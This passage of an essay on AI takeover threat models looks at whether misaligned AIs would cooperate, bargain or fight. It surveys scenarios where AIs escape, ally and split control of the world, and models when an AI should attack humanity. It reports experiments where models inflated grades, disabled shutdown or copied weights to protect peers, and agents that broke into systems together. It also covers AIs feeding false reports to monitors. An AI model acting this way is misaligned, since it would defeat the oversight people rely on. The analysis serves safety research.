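A later scenario, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), combines the two situations. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, then allies with a misaligned Chinese model. The two AIs guard against betrayal by mixing hundreds of thousands of their copies into a single organisation, so that neither can seize power alone. But they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and an aligned American AI is about to overtake them, so they settle with it instead. The Chinese model gets half of space, Agent-4 a quarter,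 and the aligned AI and its human allies the last quarter. A new system, Consensus-1, enforces the bargain.

The second scenario adds less support than an independent one would, because its author borrowed Consensus-1 from the first. He tried other endings but ran into problems with them, and said he didn't know whether this reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. AI 2027 compares predicting such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The scenarios show how a treaty could work, but they provide little evidence that one is likely.

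Humans could also make a treaty before AIs are capable of rigging it. Rodriguez and Cox describe a 2026 sequel by Kokotajlo's team, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China do this by agreeing to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040.

### When betrayal pays

All these alliances could break down because each member might do even better by turning on the others. Suppose AIs A and B each want to rule alone. Each can attack now or wait while both grow stronger. If both wait, they are certain to defeat humanity, and each then has an even chance of defeating the other. The table gives illustrative percentages for each AI's chance of ending up in control, with A's first.

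| | B attacks first | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks first** | 20, 20 | 51, 10 |
| **A waits** | 10, 51 | 50, 50 |

If B waits, A gets 51 by attacking and 50 by waiting. If B attacks, A gets 20 by attacking and 10 by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by attacking, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 20 each, although they could have had 50 each by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. It could be good for humans, because when both AIs attack, there is a 60% chance that neither wins.

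But an AI gains only one point by attacking a partner that waits. If it also incurs a penalty *c* for the betrayal, perhaps because other AIs would refuse to deal with a traitor, attacking is worth 51 − *c*. Waiting is then the best reply to a partner that waits whenever *c* is greater than one.

That doesn't guarantee peace, because attacking is still the best reply to an attack. Each AI has to be confident that the other will wait. If *q* is the probability that it will, waiting is better when

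*q* > 10 / (9 + *c*)

With a penalty of 2, the AI must be about 91% sure of its partner, compared with only 50% for a penalty of 11. A tiny penalty makes an alliance possible, but only between AIs that already trust each other highly.

It is unclear who would impose the penalty. Humans might be too weak, and a third AI strong enough to punish the traitor might prefer to destroy both AIs. A joint successor avoids this problem because the two AIs choose its goals.

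A treaty can also raise the value of waiting. In the table, two AIs that wait get an even chance of everything, but a treaty could give each of them half for certain. An AI that would be 80% satisfied with half the world's resources would value the treaty at 80, well above the 51 it could get by attacking. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would still value half at 50, so it would attack unless breaking the treaty carried a penalty. Even two AIs of this kind share an interest, because both would rather defeat humanity and take an even chance of getting everything than have humans switch them both off.

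### Informers and unequal growth

An AI can betray an alliance by telling humans about it, which would earn the humans' trust and get rid of a competitor. In the earlier comparison between going rogue and staying loyal, a reward for informing raises *S*, the value of the best option that doesn't involve going rogue.

The more AIs join a conspiracy, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If each AI independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that 20 of them all do so is about 36%. This calculation doesn't apply to copies of one model, because whatever persuades one copy to keep quiet will probably persuade the others.

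The AI also has to believe it will get the reward. Humans could promise a misaligned AI its own data centre in return for a confession, but the AI couldn't take them to court if they broke the promise, and a frightened public might demand that they break it. If the AI expects to be worse off after confessing, it won't confess.

People would then have to believe the informer. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Safer-4 suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned, and American diplomats pass on the warning. The Chinese government thinks the warning is a trick and refuses to hand over the model, but it agrees to run some tests. DeepCent-2 passes them, perhaps because it has sabotaged them. In the 2026 scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and an aligned AI test each other. Agent-4 has already tampered with its own records, and it casts enough doubt on its accuser that the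 results look ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down, but by then a copy has reached China.

Unequal growth can also make it hard for AIs to cooperate. Suppose two AIs are equally strong today, but one will be nine times as strong as the other in a year. An even split is fair now, but the stronger AI will have good reason to demand more later. The AI that will be weaker can foresee this, so it may do better to attack at once or ask humans for help. An AI that pulls far enough ahead, as in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, would not need allies.

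AIs could prevent this by making their agreement binding before a gap in power opens. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally cooperate for a while without a binding agreement because neither can win alone. That doesn't work with the aligned American AI, which may soon be strong enough to ignore any promise it has made. The three sides therefore shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power while they build Consensus-1. Even then, the AIs are not entirely sure it will work as designed.

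### Many different systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the view that highly capable AIs would inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which restates an argument from his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he says that collusion tends to get harder as AIs become more numerous and as their abilities, knowledge and roles become more diverse and adversarial. Collusion might be easy for a few similar AIs that can talk freely, but it would be much harder for many different ones with little contact, especially if a single defector could expose them.

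To refute the claim that AIs will inevitably collude, Drexler needs only one workable arrangement of the systems in which they wouldn't. Ruthenis's argument doesn't show that AIs would collude however people arranged them. It may show that AIs in close contact would often find a deal, but people can influence how much contact they have and how similar they are.

The AIs Drexler has in mind answer questions and have no goals of their own in the world. The ones in AI 2027 run companies, guard data centres and command weapons for two rival countries, and nobody chose that arrangement to prevent collusion. A company under pressure may also find it cheaper to use its best model for everything than to maintain a variety of models.

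Having many AIs protects humans most when a takeover needs every AI to take part. If it needs only some of them, a larger population provides more potential recruits. Suppose one AI in ten would join a takeover that requires five participants. A group of ten AIs will almost never contain enough willing AIs, while a group of a hundred usually will. The willing AIs would still have to find each other without approaching any of the ninety or so others that might report them.

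## Evidence on whether AI systems cooperate and fail alike

Researchers can use current models to test two premises behind the arguments about misaligned AIs: that AIs can and will work together, and that different AIs tend to go wrong in the same way. In the experiments, language models play games, set prices, grade each other's work and fight over shared computers. The stakes are tiny compared with control of the world, so the results are only indirect evidence.

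### Cooperation in repeated games

The prisoner's dilemma, discussed in the previous section, is a standard test of cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played it for ten rounds, along with 37 other games. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 5 points and the other got none. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. People who play a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

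A model's developer was a better predictor of how much it cooperated than its size or reasoning ability, but a company's models can change so quickly that older ones are a poor guide to newer ones. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a few generations, reversing which company's models cooperated more.

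The models differed much less in coordination games, where players do well by making compatible choices, with all 25 scoring between 0.62 and 0.85. So most models can coordinate when their interests agree, and they differ mainly in whether they will give something up to help another player.

Nobody can punish a player who defects in the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. In theory, both players should therefore expect defection in that round and defect in the round before as well, and so on back to the first. Human players cooperate in the last round about 10 to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and stayed above 54% through the ninth, but never cooperated in the tenth.

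The Gemini pattern would be enough for misaligned AIs to cause a catastrophe together. Two AIs that behaved this way would turn on each other only after they no longer needed each other, and by then humans would already have lost.

Cooperation also depends on details of the set-up. *The Memory Curse* (2026) measured it in four games while varying how much past play the models could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time, however long the history was. In another game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated every time with no history, 0.2% of the time with a history length of one, 99.3% with a length of three, and never with a length of five. An AI this erratic would be unreliable in a conspiracy with other AIs, though neither Llama model is close to the frontier in late 2026.

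It isn't clear whether more capable models cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) used a public goods game, where each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone equally. Models that reason at length before answering tended to leave the contributions to others. Misaligned AIs that behaved this way while conspiring would each try to leave the risks to the others. But Affonso found that larger models cooperated more than smaller ones of the same generation. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time, while its four largest models did so about 70% of the time.

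A model can cooperate in these games without sharing a long-term goal with the other player. Claude may cooperate because its training rewarded fairness, and an AI that cares about fairness might be the least likely to join a plot against people.

### Price-fixing

Pricing experiments come closer to the coordinated case, because the sellers cooperate at buyers' expense. When competing sellers keep prices high without an agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

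Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the experiment that started this line of work. As described in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), two copies of GPT-4 each set prices for a firm over 300 periods. Each was told to maximise long-run profit and given a record of recent results and its own notes from earlier periods. The copies couldn't communicate and weren't told anything about coordinating. They soon settled on prices above the competitive level, and their notes included concerns about starting a price war. Seemingly harmless changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went.

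Since both sellers ran the same model, the result didn't show whether models from different companies would collude. Lee tested this with four sellers and four models, the cheapest ones from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. If all four sellers charge the price that is best for them as a group, each earns 0.20 per period. One that undercuts the rest can earn 0.34, which leaves the others with 0.08 each, so there is a strong temptation to cheat. Lee measures collusion as

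Δ = (*π* − *π*<sub>N</sub>) / (*π*<sub>M</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>)

where *π* is the sellers' average profit, *π*<sub>N</sub> is their profit under ordinary competition (0.08), and *π*<sub>M</sub> is their profit when they act as a perfect cartel (0.20). A score of 0 means competitive profits and a score of 1 means cartel profits.

When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude scored 0.79, Gemini 0.72 and DeepSeek 0.24. Claude's score corresponds to a profit of about 0.18 per seller per period, more than twice the competitive profit. The GPT sellers weren't competing either, but they gained nothing because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers.

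Mixing the models made no significant difference on average. Markets with one seller from each model were less collusive than the average same-model market, and two GPT sellers were enough to stop prices from settling. But markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than their members' same-model markets. Gemini opened with the highest price, and the other models followed, charging slightly less. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, even though it did the most to raise the price.

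In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied other things about the sellers. They told some sellers to care about long-run profit ("patient") and others to care only about immediate profit. They mostly used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
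| Two sellers, one with less data about the market | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one running a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

These results partly support Drexler's view that collusion gets harder as AIs become more numerous and more varied. Five sellers barely colluded, and differences in goals or information cut the price rise by more than half. But a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Lee's results suggest that buying AIs from different companies doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. People who want to keep AIs from colluding would do better to give them different goals and information.

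Communication makes collusion much easier. In an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight sellers with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the sellers still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Keppo and colleagues' limit of about four sellers may therefore depend on the model and the market.

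Price-fixing is very different from a takeover, however. Every seller in these experiments had instructions to make money, and forming a cartel makes money. Customers lose, but each seller's principal gains, so the sellers could all be intent-aligned. The results support the premise that AIs can coordinate without sending messages, but we can infer very little from them about whether AIs would coordinate against their own principals. They may even be mildly good news for the aligned scenario, since a price war is a conflict that hurts every seller, and obedient AIs serving rival firms often avoided one.

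### Protecting other AIs

Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would disobey instructions when following them would lead to another AI's shutdown or deletion. They asked each model to evaluate the other AI or to manage the server that held the other AI's weights. Some models inflated the grade, switched off the shutdown mechanism or copied the weights to another machine. Models did this more often when company records showed that the two AIs had worked well together.

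*Peer preservation in LLMs, a replication and deep dive* repeated the parts of the experiment with the clearest results, using five models and 50 trials for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The effect of a good relationship appeared again in most scenarios. The exact rates matched the original less closely, and those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points.

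The replication also included trials in which the colleague was a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, the models did not protect the AI significantly more or less than the human. They seem to bend the rules for colleagues in general, which is a problem for oversight but isn't evidence that AIs side with each other against people.

A model can also favour related models without being loyal to them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models to mark other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they had often made the same mistakes and so marked wrong answers as correct. An AI monitor could fail to flag a related AI's bad behaviour for the same reason. That wouldn't count as coordination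 under Carlsmith's definition, so the finding is relevant to the uncoordinated case.

The closest thing so far to misaligned AIs acting together happened by accident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests found ways to communicate and broke into other systems together, though they sometimes got in each other's way. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began because the agents generalised from being trained to work in teams.

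Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation), says there is no evidence so far that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others. This weakens the hope that some AIs would expose a conspiracy. But the agents that joined were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so the incident doesn't show what a typical agent would have done. They were working under reduced safeguards and trying to get the answers to a test. They gained a lot of unauthorised access, but none seems to have had a long-term plan for using it.

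### Failures to work together

AIs also often fail to cooperate, even when they are copies of the same model. Anthropic gave three copies of one Claude model access to a shared program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They killed each other's processes, locked each other out and disguised their own code.

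How these fights ended depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 trials with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. The stronger models often locked the others out before making peace, so they weren't simply more peaceful.

Here, conflicting instructions were enough to turn copies against each other, at least for a while, which bears on Kokotajlo's suggestion that AIs with the same base model would form a faction. This is also a small example of how aligned AIs serving rivals can go wrong, because each copy was trying to do what it had been told and went far beyond anything a reasonable user would want.

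The truces are less reassuring than they sound because the AIs put a deal with each other ahead of their users' instructions. In several trials with Mythos 5, the copies agreed to hold a performance contest, and the losers gave up their assigned task to honour the agreement. One copy looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour its own language. A human would probably have approved of ending the fight, but for misaligned AIs to act together, they would have to put such deals first even when humans would object.

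The problems in larger groups were more ordinary. Anthropic asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, and all the games were bad. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents produced a lot of conflicting code and abandoned most of it. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by sharing hardly any work. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared code and combined most of it successfully.

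In another test, groups of four agents had to choose between two options when each member knew something the others didn't. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of other models. Those other groups did worse because members didn't share the decisive facts, or didn't press them once the group favored the wrong option.

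Teams do better when the work divides easily. A team of 45 Mythos Preview agents found 266 software flaws, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. In the areas both searched, the team and the independent agents used similar amounts of computation per flaw.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* predicts failures like these for AIs trained on fixed data and fixed tests. In its example, competing AIs that book restaurant tables make phantom bookings to get the best seats for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty. Each AI has done what its owner wanted, so this is a mild version of aligned AIs serving rivals.

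The paper's argument is less reassuring about conspiracy than its title suggests. "Cooperation" in the paper means the process through which a society settles on arrangements that are good for its members. That excludes price-fixing and would exclude a plot against humans, so an AI could be uncooperative in this sense and still be very good at conspiring. The paper offers an argument rather than an experiment, and Anthropic's results only partly fit it. Newer models are better at making peace and sharing facts, but the improvement is uneven and doesn't follow automatically from greater ability.

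### Shared mistakes and shared dispositions

The evidence that AIs make the same mistakes is stronger. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, as did accurate models from different companies, so models' remaining mistakes may become more alike as they improve.

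Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as AI systems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares AI systems with human forecasters instead. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The true gap could be smaller, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same questions, and an event that surprises everyone will make any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction.

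Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes the danger as a monoculture, by analogy with a field where every plant is vulnerable to the same disease. If several AIs check a piece of work and all approve it, the agreement looks reassuring, but they may all have the same blind spot. Kim and colleagues simulated this in hiring. Each of 20 firms picked a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3%. (Some of the difference is legitimate, since good judges should agree about weak applicants.)

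AIs built on the same model can also make the same choice at the same moment. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on its game project, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's score. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

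These findings are most relevant to the uncoordinated case, which requires a reason for several AIs to go rogue at around the same time. Copies that face the same situation may react the same way without any plan. Anthropic expects real-world agents to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run the same model.

But two AIs can get the same chemistry question wrong and still have completely different goals. Correlated misalignment depends on whether AIs have similar dispositions, and Affonso's results are evidence against a monoculture there. Models from different companies were about equally good at strategy, yet their willingness to cooperate ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. But Anthropic's four largest models were all between 69% and 71.5%. Dispositions seem to be highly correlated within some companies and much less correlated between companies.

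Models from several companies share some bad habits, such as colluding on prices and protecting other AIs. Many developers use similar training methods, which might produce similar bad habits as well as similar abilities. Nobody has measured how strongly serious misalignment is correlated across companies, and doing so would be hard before there are clear examples of it.

Dispositions might also spread from one AI to another. Anderson describes how agents could pick up bad ideas by reading each other's messages, and how something in a shared environment could set off the same misbehaviour in all of them. Either way, many copies could suddenly turn against their instructions, even if none had a hidden goal beforehand. He therefore recommends using models from a different family to monitor AIs.

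Traits can also spread between models more slowly through training data, because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote. In a process called subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them. Anderson suggests that a tendency to form unauthorised groups could pass between generations of models this way, even if developers filter out every mention of past incidents. This is still a conjecture about group behaviour, and showing that a new model had inherited an older model's long-term goals would require a different experiment.

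## Misaligned AIs that pursue separate goals

AIs that fail in similar ways could take control away from humans without cooperating. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this could happen in a world that already relies on AIs for much of its work. Human goals slowly lose influence, and the whole system may eventually break down. Christiano rejects the usual picture of one malicious AI that catches its creators by surprise.

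Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in lectures in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk of a takeover next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own make the decisions that matter, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little success as one person trying to stop the American military. A takeover could fit this definition even if the AIs had quite different goals.

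### Good scores and bad results

An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn by trial and error to help Bob decide whether he should, because nobody can score the answer. *What failure looks like* gives other pairs, such as reducing reported crime versus preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper versus increasing their real control over resources. In each pair, machine learning helps far more with the goal that people can measure.

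Suppose a police force scores its AI on how few burglaries people report. Preventing a burglary costs £1,000, and discouraging a victim from reporting one costs £10. The AI can therefore reduce the number of reports 100 times as much per pound by suppressing them, even if it has no ill will toward the victims.

Christiano expects the same thing to happen throughout society. Companies' AIs raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and investors' AI advisers convince them that their money is changing the world when it isn't. These AIs don't have to help each other. Each increases its own metric, and what people actually want becomes only a weak influence on what happens, among many others.

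This is a loose fit for the uncoordinated case, because no AI ever attempts a takeover. The AIs don't need a reason to act at around the same time, since each pursues its goals all the time. People may never agree that something has gone wrong. They do get richer for a while, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano told AXRP that once people had handed their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, the change would be very hard to reverse, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AIs, would oppose reversing it.

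Companies and governments already optimize for bad metrics, and people have often corrected the problem. Christiano accepts that the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. His argument depends on these corrections eventually failing.

### Fixes that work for a while

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes how AIs might fail. AIs run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and humans no longer understand the details, so they judge the AIs by results. Some early results are fraudulent. An AI financial adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. The AIs running a factory collude with its auditors to report excellent earnings that don't exist. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city after making sure the city's messages will report that all is well.

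People fix these problems quite easily. If they discover a fraud later, they penalise the AI that committed it, so AIs learn to avoid any fraud that someone will eventually discover. People also audit the auditors, and add satellites and hundreds of cameras that can be checked against each other. When criminals start using untraceable drones, new rules and more surveillance make the drones traceable and the cities safe again.

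But every fix trains the AIs to keep signs of trouble from reaching humans. This amounts to preventing trouble only as long as humans can find out what happened. As the world gets more complicated, AIs build the sensors, run the communications and write the safety rules. People train watchdog AIs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always come up with something frightening, and eventually nobody can tell real warnings from false ones. Sceptical auditors report problems that they can't demonstrate in a way humans can follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find machinery whose purpose they can't work out.

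Eventually, the AIs seize the sensors and data centres and permanently feed themselves reports that everything is perfect. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere.

Rival AIs ought to be most useful to humans at this point. The AIs in the story compete in many ways, and a security AI could earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano answers that humans couldn't recognise a true warning. If one AI could prove its case in terms people understood, the plan would probably fail, so the story depends heavily on how much AIs can explain to us. The ending may also involve some coordination. The AIs all gain from the same false reports, but seizing the sensors at the same time would be easier if each AI expected the others to take part.

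Christiano doesn't offer the story as his main prediction. In it, alignment is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he places the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He thinks a real society might fall into chaos much earlier, with AIs committing fraud everywhere and nobody able to restore order. More time would help, because people could use it to solve the underlying problem.

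In the November interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better scoring and fixes for AIs that cheat their tests will help for the next few generations of models. Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

### Failures that spread

The second half of *What failure looks like* describes AIs that seek influence for its own sake or to achieve another goal. A capable AI of this kind would score well in training, because developers give more influence to systems that score well. If developers favour AIs that seem honest and helpful, an influence-seeking AI will seem that way. Developers could use other AIs to catch it, but those AIs face the same training pressures.

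Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Training changes an AI gradually, so the AI might learn roughly the right goals before it is capable enough to fake them. He still finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

At first these AIs mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one misbehaves openly. For example, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources when people try to switch it off. Humans can deal with one such failure, but as they automate more, they reach a point where they couldn't recover if many systems failed at the same time. An influence-seeking AI that recognises this has much less reason to keep behaving well.

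The trigger could be a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail, which makes conditions stranger for the rest, and more of them fail because nothing in their training prepared them for it. Frightened people make mistakes as well. Suppose that each failing system makes *r* others fail on average. If *r* is below 1, a single failure leads to a total of

1 / (1 − *r*)

failures. That is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is above 1, the failures can spread until there is hardly anything left to fail. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a society could come through many small shocks and then collapse after becoming slightly more interconnected. Using the same model everywhere would raise *r*, since a situation that confuses one copy will probably confuse the others.

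People recover from blackouts and financial crashes, but Christiano thinks a cascade like this would be different because it would leave behind many influence-seeking systems too sophisticated to get rid of. Without them, it would be an ordinary accident on a huge scale. People might also lose control with very little destruction. For example, military leaders might give an order, find that their automated forces ignore it, and then find that the forces they send to deal with the problem ignore them too.

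Humans might also disagree about whom to fight. Christiano said in Toronto that an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut AI systems down by force, ordinary people might not know whether the AIs were out of control or the government was abusing its power.

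### Humans as bystanders

Misaligned AIs could also harm humans while fighting each other. They might destroy power stations to disable an enemy's computers, or take over farmland to build new ones. Some of the usual restraints on war might be missing, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's phrase "civilian casualty" makes this sound like an ordinary war.

Armies spare enemy civilians partly because they have civilians of their own to protect. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory, which would make it hard for them and humans to agree on limits to a war. He adds that data centres may be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people. Both points also apply to a war between two AIs. Neither would lose civilians of its own if a city were destroyed, so neither could threaten the other's civilians in return.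 An AI that depended on human workers would have some reason to protect them, but only until robots could do the work.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons why two AIs might fight even when a deal would be better for both. The AIs may hide their real strength from each other, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises.

Rivalry among misaligned AIs may not keep humans safe. The better the AIs are at making deals, the less likely they are to fight each other, but the more likely they are to agree to take power from humans. Humans would do best if the AIs distrusted each other too much to join forces but not enough to go to war, and it's hard to see how anyone could keep them in that state.

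A war between AIs might not disempower humans permanently. The AIs depend on electricity and chip factories, but humans lived without either for most of their history, although in far smaller numbers. If the AIs destroyed each other's machines, the surviving humans might be able to rebuild. The catastrophe would be permanent only if the war killed nearly everyone or left an AI in control.

### Would a large population of AIs protect humans?

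In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment, one AI in ten is aligned, so if a single AI wins out, humans have a 10% chance of being safe. A large population of AIs would almost certainly include some aligned ones, but how well those would protect humans depends on how many of the AIs humans need on their side.

The table compares a single winner with 100 equally powerful AIs in two cases. In the first, each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. In the second, the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned.

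| Share of AIs that humans need | One winner | 100 independent AIs | 100 AIs that turn out alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 98% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.2% | 10% |

The large population is much safer than a single winner if aligned AIs can protect humans with a 5% share of the population, but much more dangerous if they need 20%. This is because a large population will almost never contain twice as many aligned AIs as expected. Independence makes the result more predictable, which helps humans only if the expected number of aligned AIs is enough to protect them.

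If a tenth of the AIs are aligned, they may also have less than a tenth of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention a possible "alignment tax", meaning that the extra constraints on aligned AIs make them slightly less capable. Developers could make the AIs more independent by building them in different ways, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that one alignment method might then not work on all of them. If the variety lowered each AI's chance of being aligned from 10% to 5%, the 98% in the table would fall to 56%. Having more AIs also makes them harder to supervise. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with a questioner that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human work goes into each one.

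Humans could also join coalitions with AIs that don't share their values, much as some native peoples gained influence for a time by playing rival empires off against each other. This works only while humans have something to offer, and they could have very little if AIs do all the work and fighting.

The thought experiment also requires lasting wars to be rare. A single winner poses a one-time risk, whereas rival AIs pose some risk of a disastrous war every year. If that risk were 2% a year and humans were otherwise safe, their chance of survival would fall to 10% after about 114 years. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a single winner could be safer if wars are likely enough, but they don't estimate how likely wars are.

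### Attack now or wait

Rivalry might protect humans in another way, by forcing misaligned AIs to attack before they are ready. An AI that waits gets stronger, but developers keep building more AIs, and each of them is a threat to it. A simple model shows the trade-off. Suppose only one AI can get what it wants in the end. It has to defeat humanity and then win a war against its rivals, in which every contender has the same chance. Its overall prospects are

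*P* / *N*

where *P* is its chance of defeating humanity if it attacks now, and *N* is the effective number of contenders, including itself. The number is "effective" because a weak newcomer counts as less than one contender and a strong one as more.

Both scenarios start with one contender that has a 1% chance of defeating humanity. In the "fast learner" columns, the AI's chance doubles every year and the number of contenders grows by half. In the "slow learner" columns, the chance grows by half every year and the number of contenders doubles.

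| Year | Fast learner: *P* / *N* | Prospects | Slow learner: *P* / *N* | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% / 1 | 1% | 1% / 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% / 3.4 | 2.4% | 3.4% / 8 | 0.42% |
| 6 | 64% / 11.4 | 5.6% | 11.4% / 64 | 0.18% |

The fast learner should wait about six and a half years, until it is certain to defeat humanity. Its prospects improve until then and fall by a third with each further year of delay. The slow learner should attack at once, even though it will almost certainly fail, because its prospects will only get worse. This would be true even if its initial chance of success were 0.001%. So the AIs least likely to catch up have the most reason to attack early.

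Even the fast learner may not wait until it is certain to win. If it had another plan that was ready after three years but could never be more than 50% likely to succeed, that plan would give it an overall chance of winning of nearly 15%, because it would have so few rivals.

Developers make this pressure worse by releasing new versions. A new version with slightly different goals is a rival to the old one, and the old one knows roughly when it will arrive. AIs that are about to be replaced might therefore be among the first to try something desperate.

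On these assumptions, humans should expect many failed attempts long before any AI could succeed. They would see clumsy escapes, old versions sabotaging new ones, and AIs informing on each other. Whenever one AI got close to winning, the others would have good reason to help humans stop it. An AI might stage a small disaster and blame it on a rival to frighten humans into slowing AI development. Suppose this halved the slow learner's chance of defeating humanity but cut the growth in contenders from 100% to 20% a year. It would be back where it started in just over three years, and better off after that.

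All this depends on the AI having nothing to lose. In the earlier comparison between going rogue and staying loyal, an AI with a 1% chance of success would attack only if its other options were very bad. The slow learner's options are that bad because the model assumes that some rival will eventually destroy it. An AI that would be content with a small share of the world, or that doesn't much mind if its successor has different goals, has no reason to gamble. The growth rates are also invented, and a small change in either can make an AI attack when it would otherwise have waited.

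Christiano is less hopeful about warnings. In *What failure looks like*, he suggests that if people get good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one before the catastrophe. He and the model could each be right about different AIs. Humans would catch the impatient ones, leaving those with good reasons to wait. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 don't settle the matter, because they were seeking test answers rather than power.

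Failed attempts help humans only if people respond with more than another patch. In Christiano's other story, people respond to every early fraud, but each response makes the AIs better at hiding the next one.

### Peace with humans

An AI that can't rely on other AIs might prefer trading with humans to fighting them. War is risky and expensive, and an AI could get rich legally if it worked better and faster than any person. If it took humans' property by force, it would weaken the rules that stop other AIs from taking its own. It will also become obsolete one day, so it might want a system that protects those who have become obsolete.

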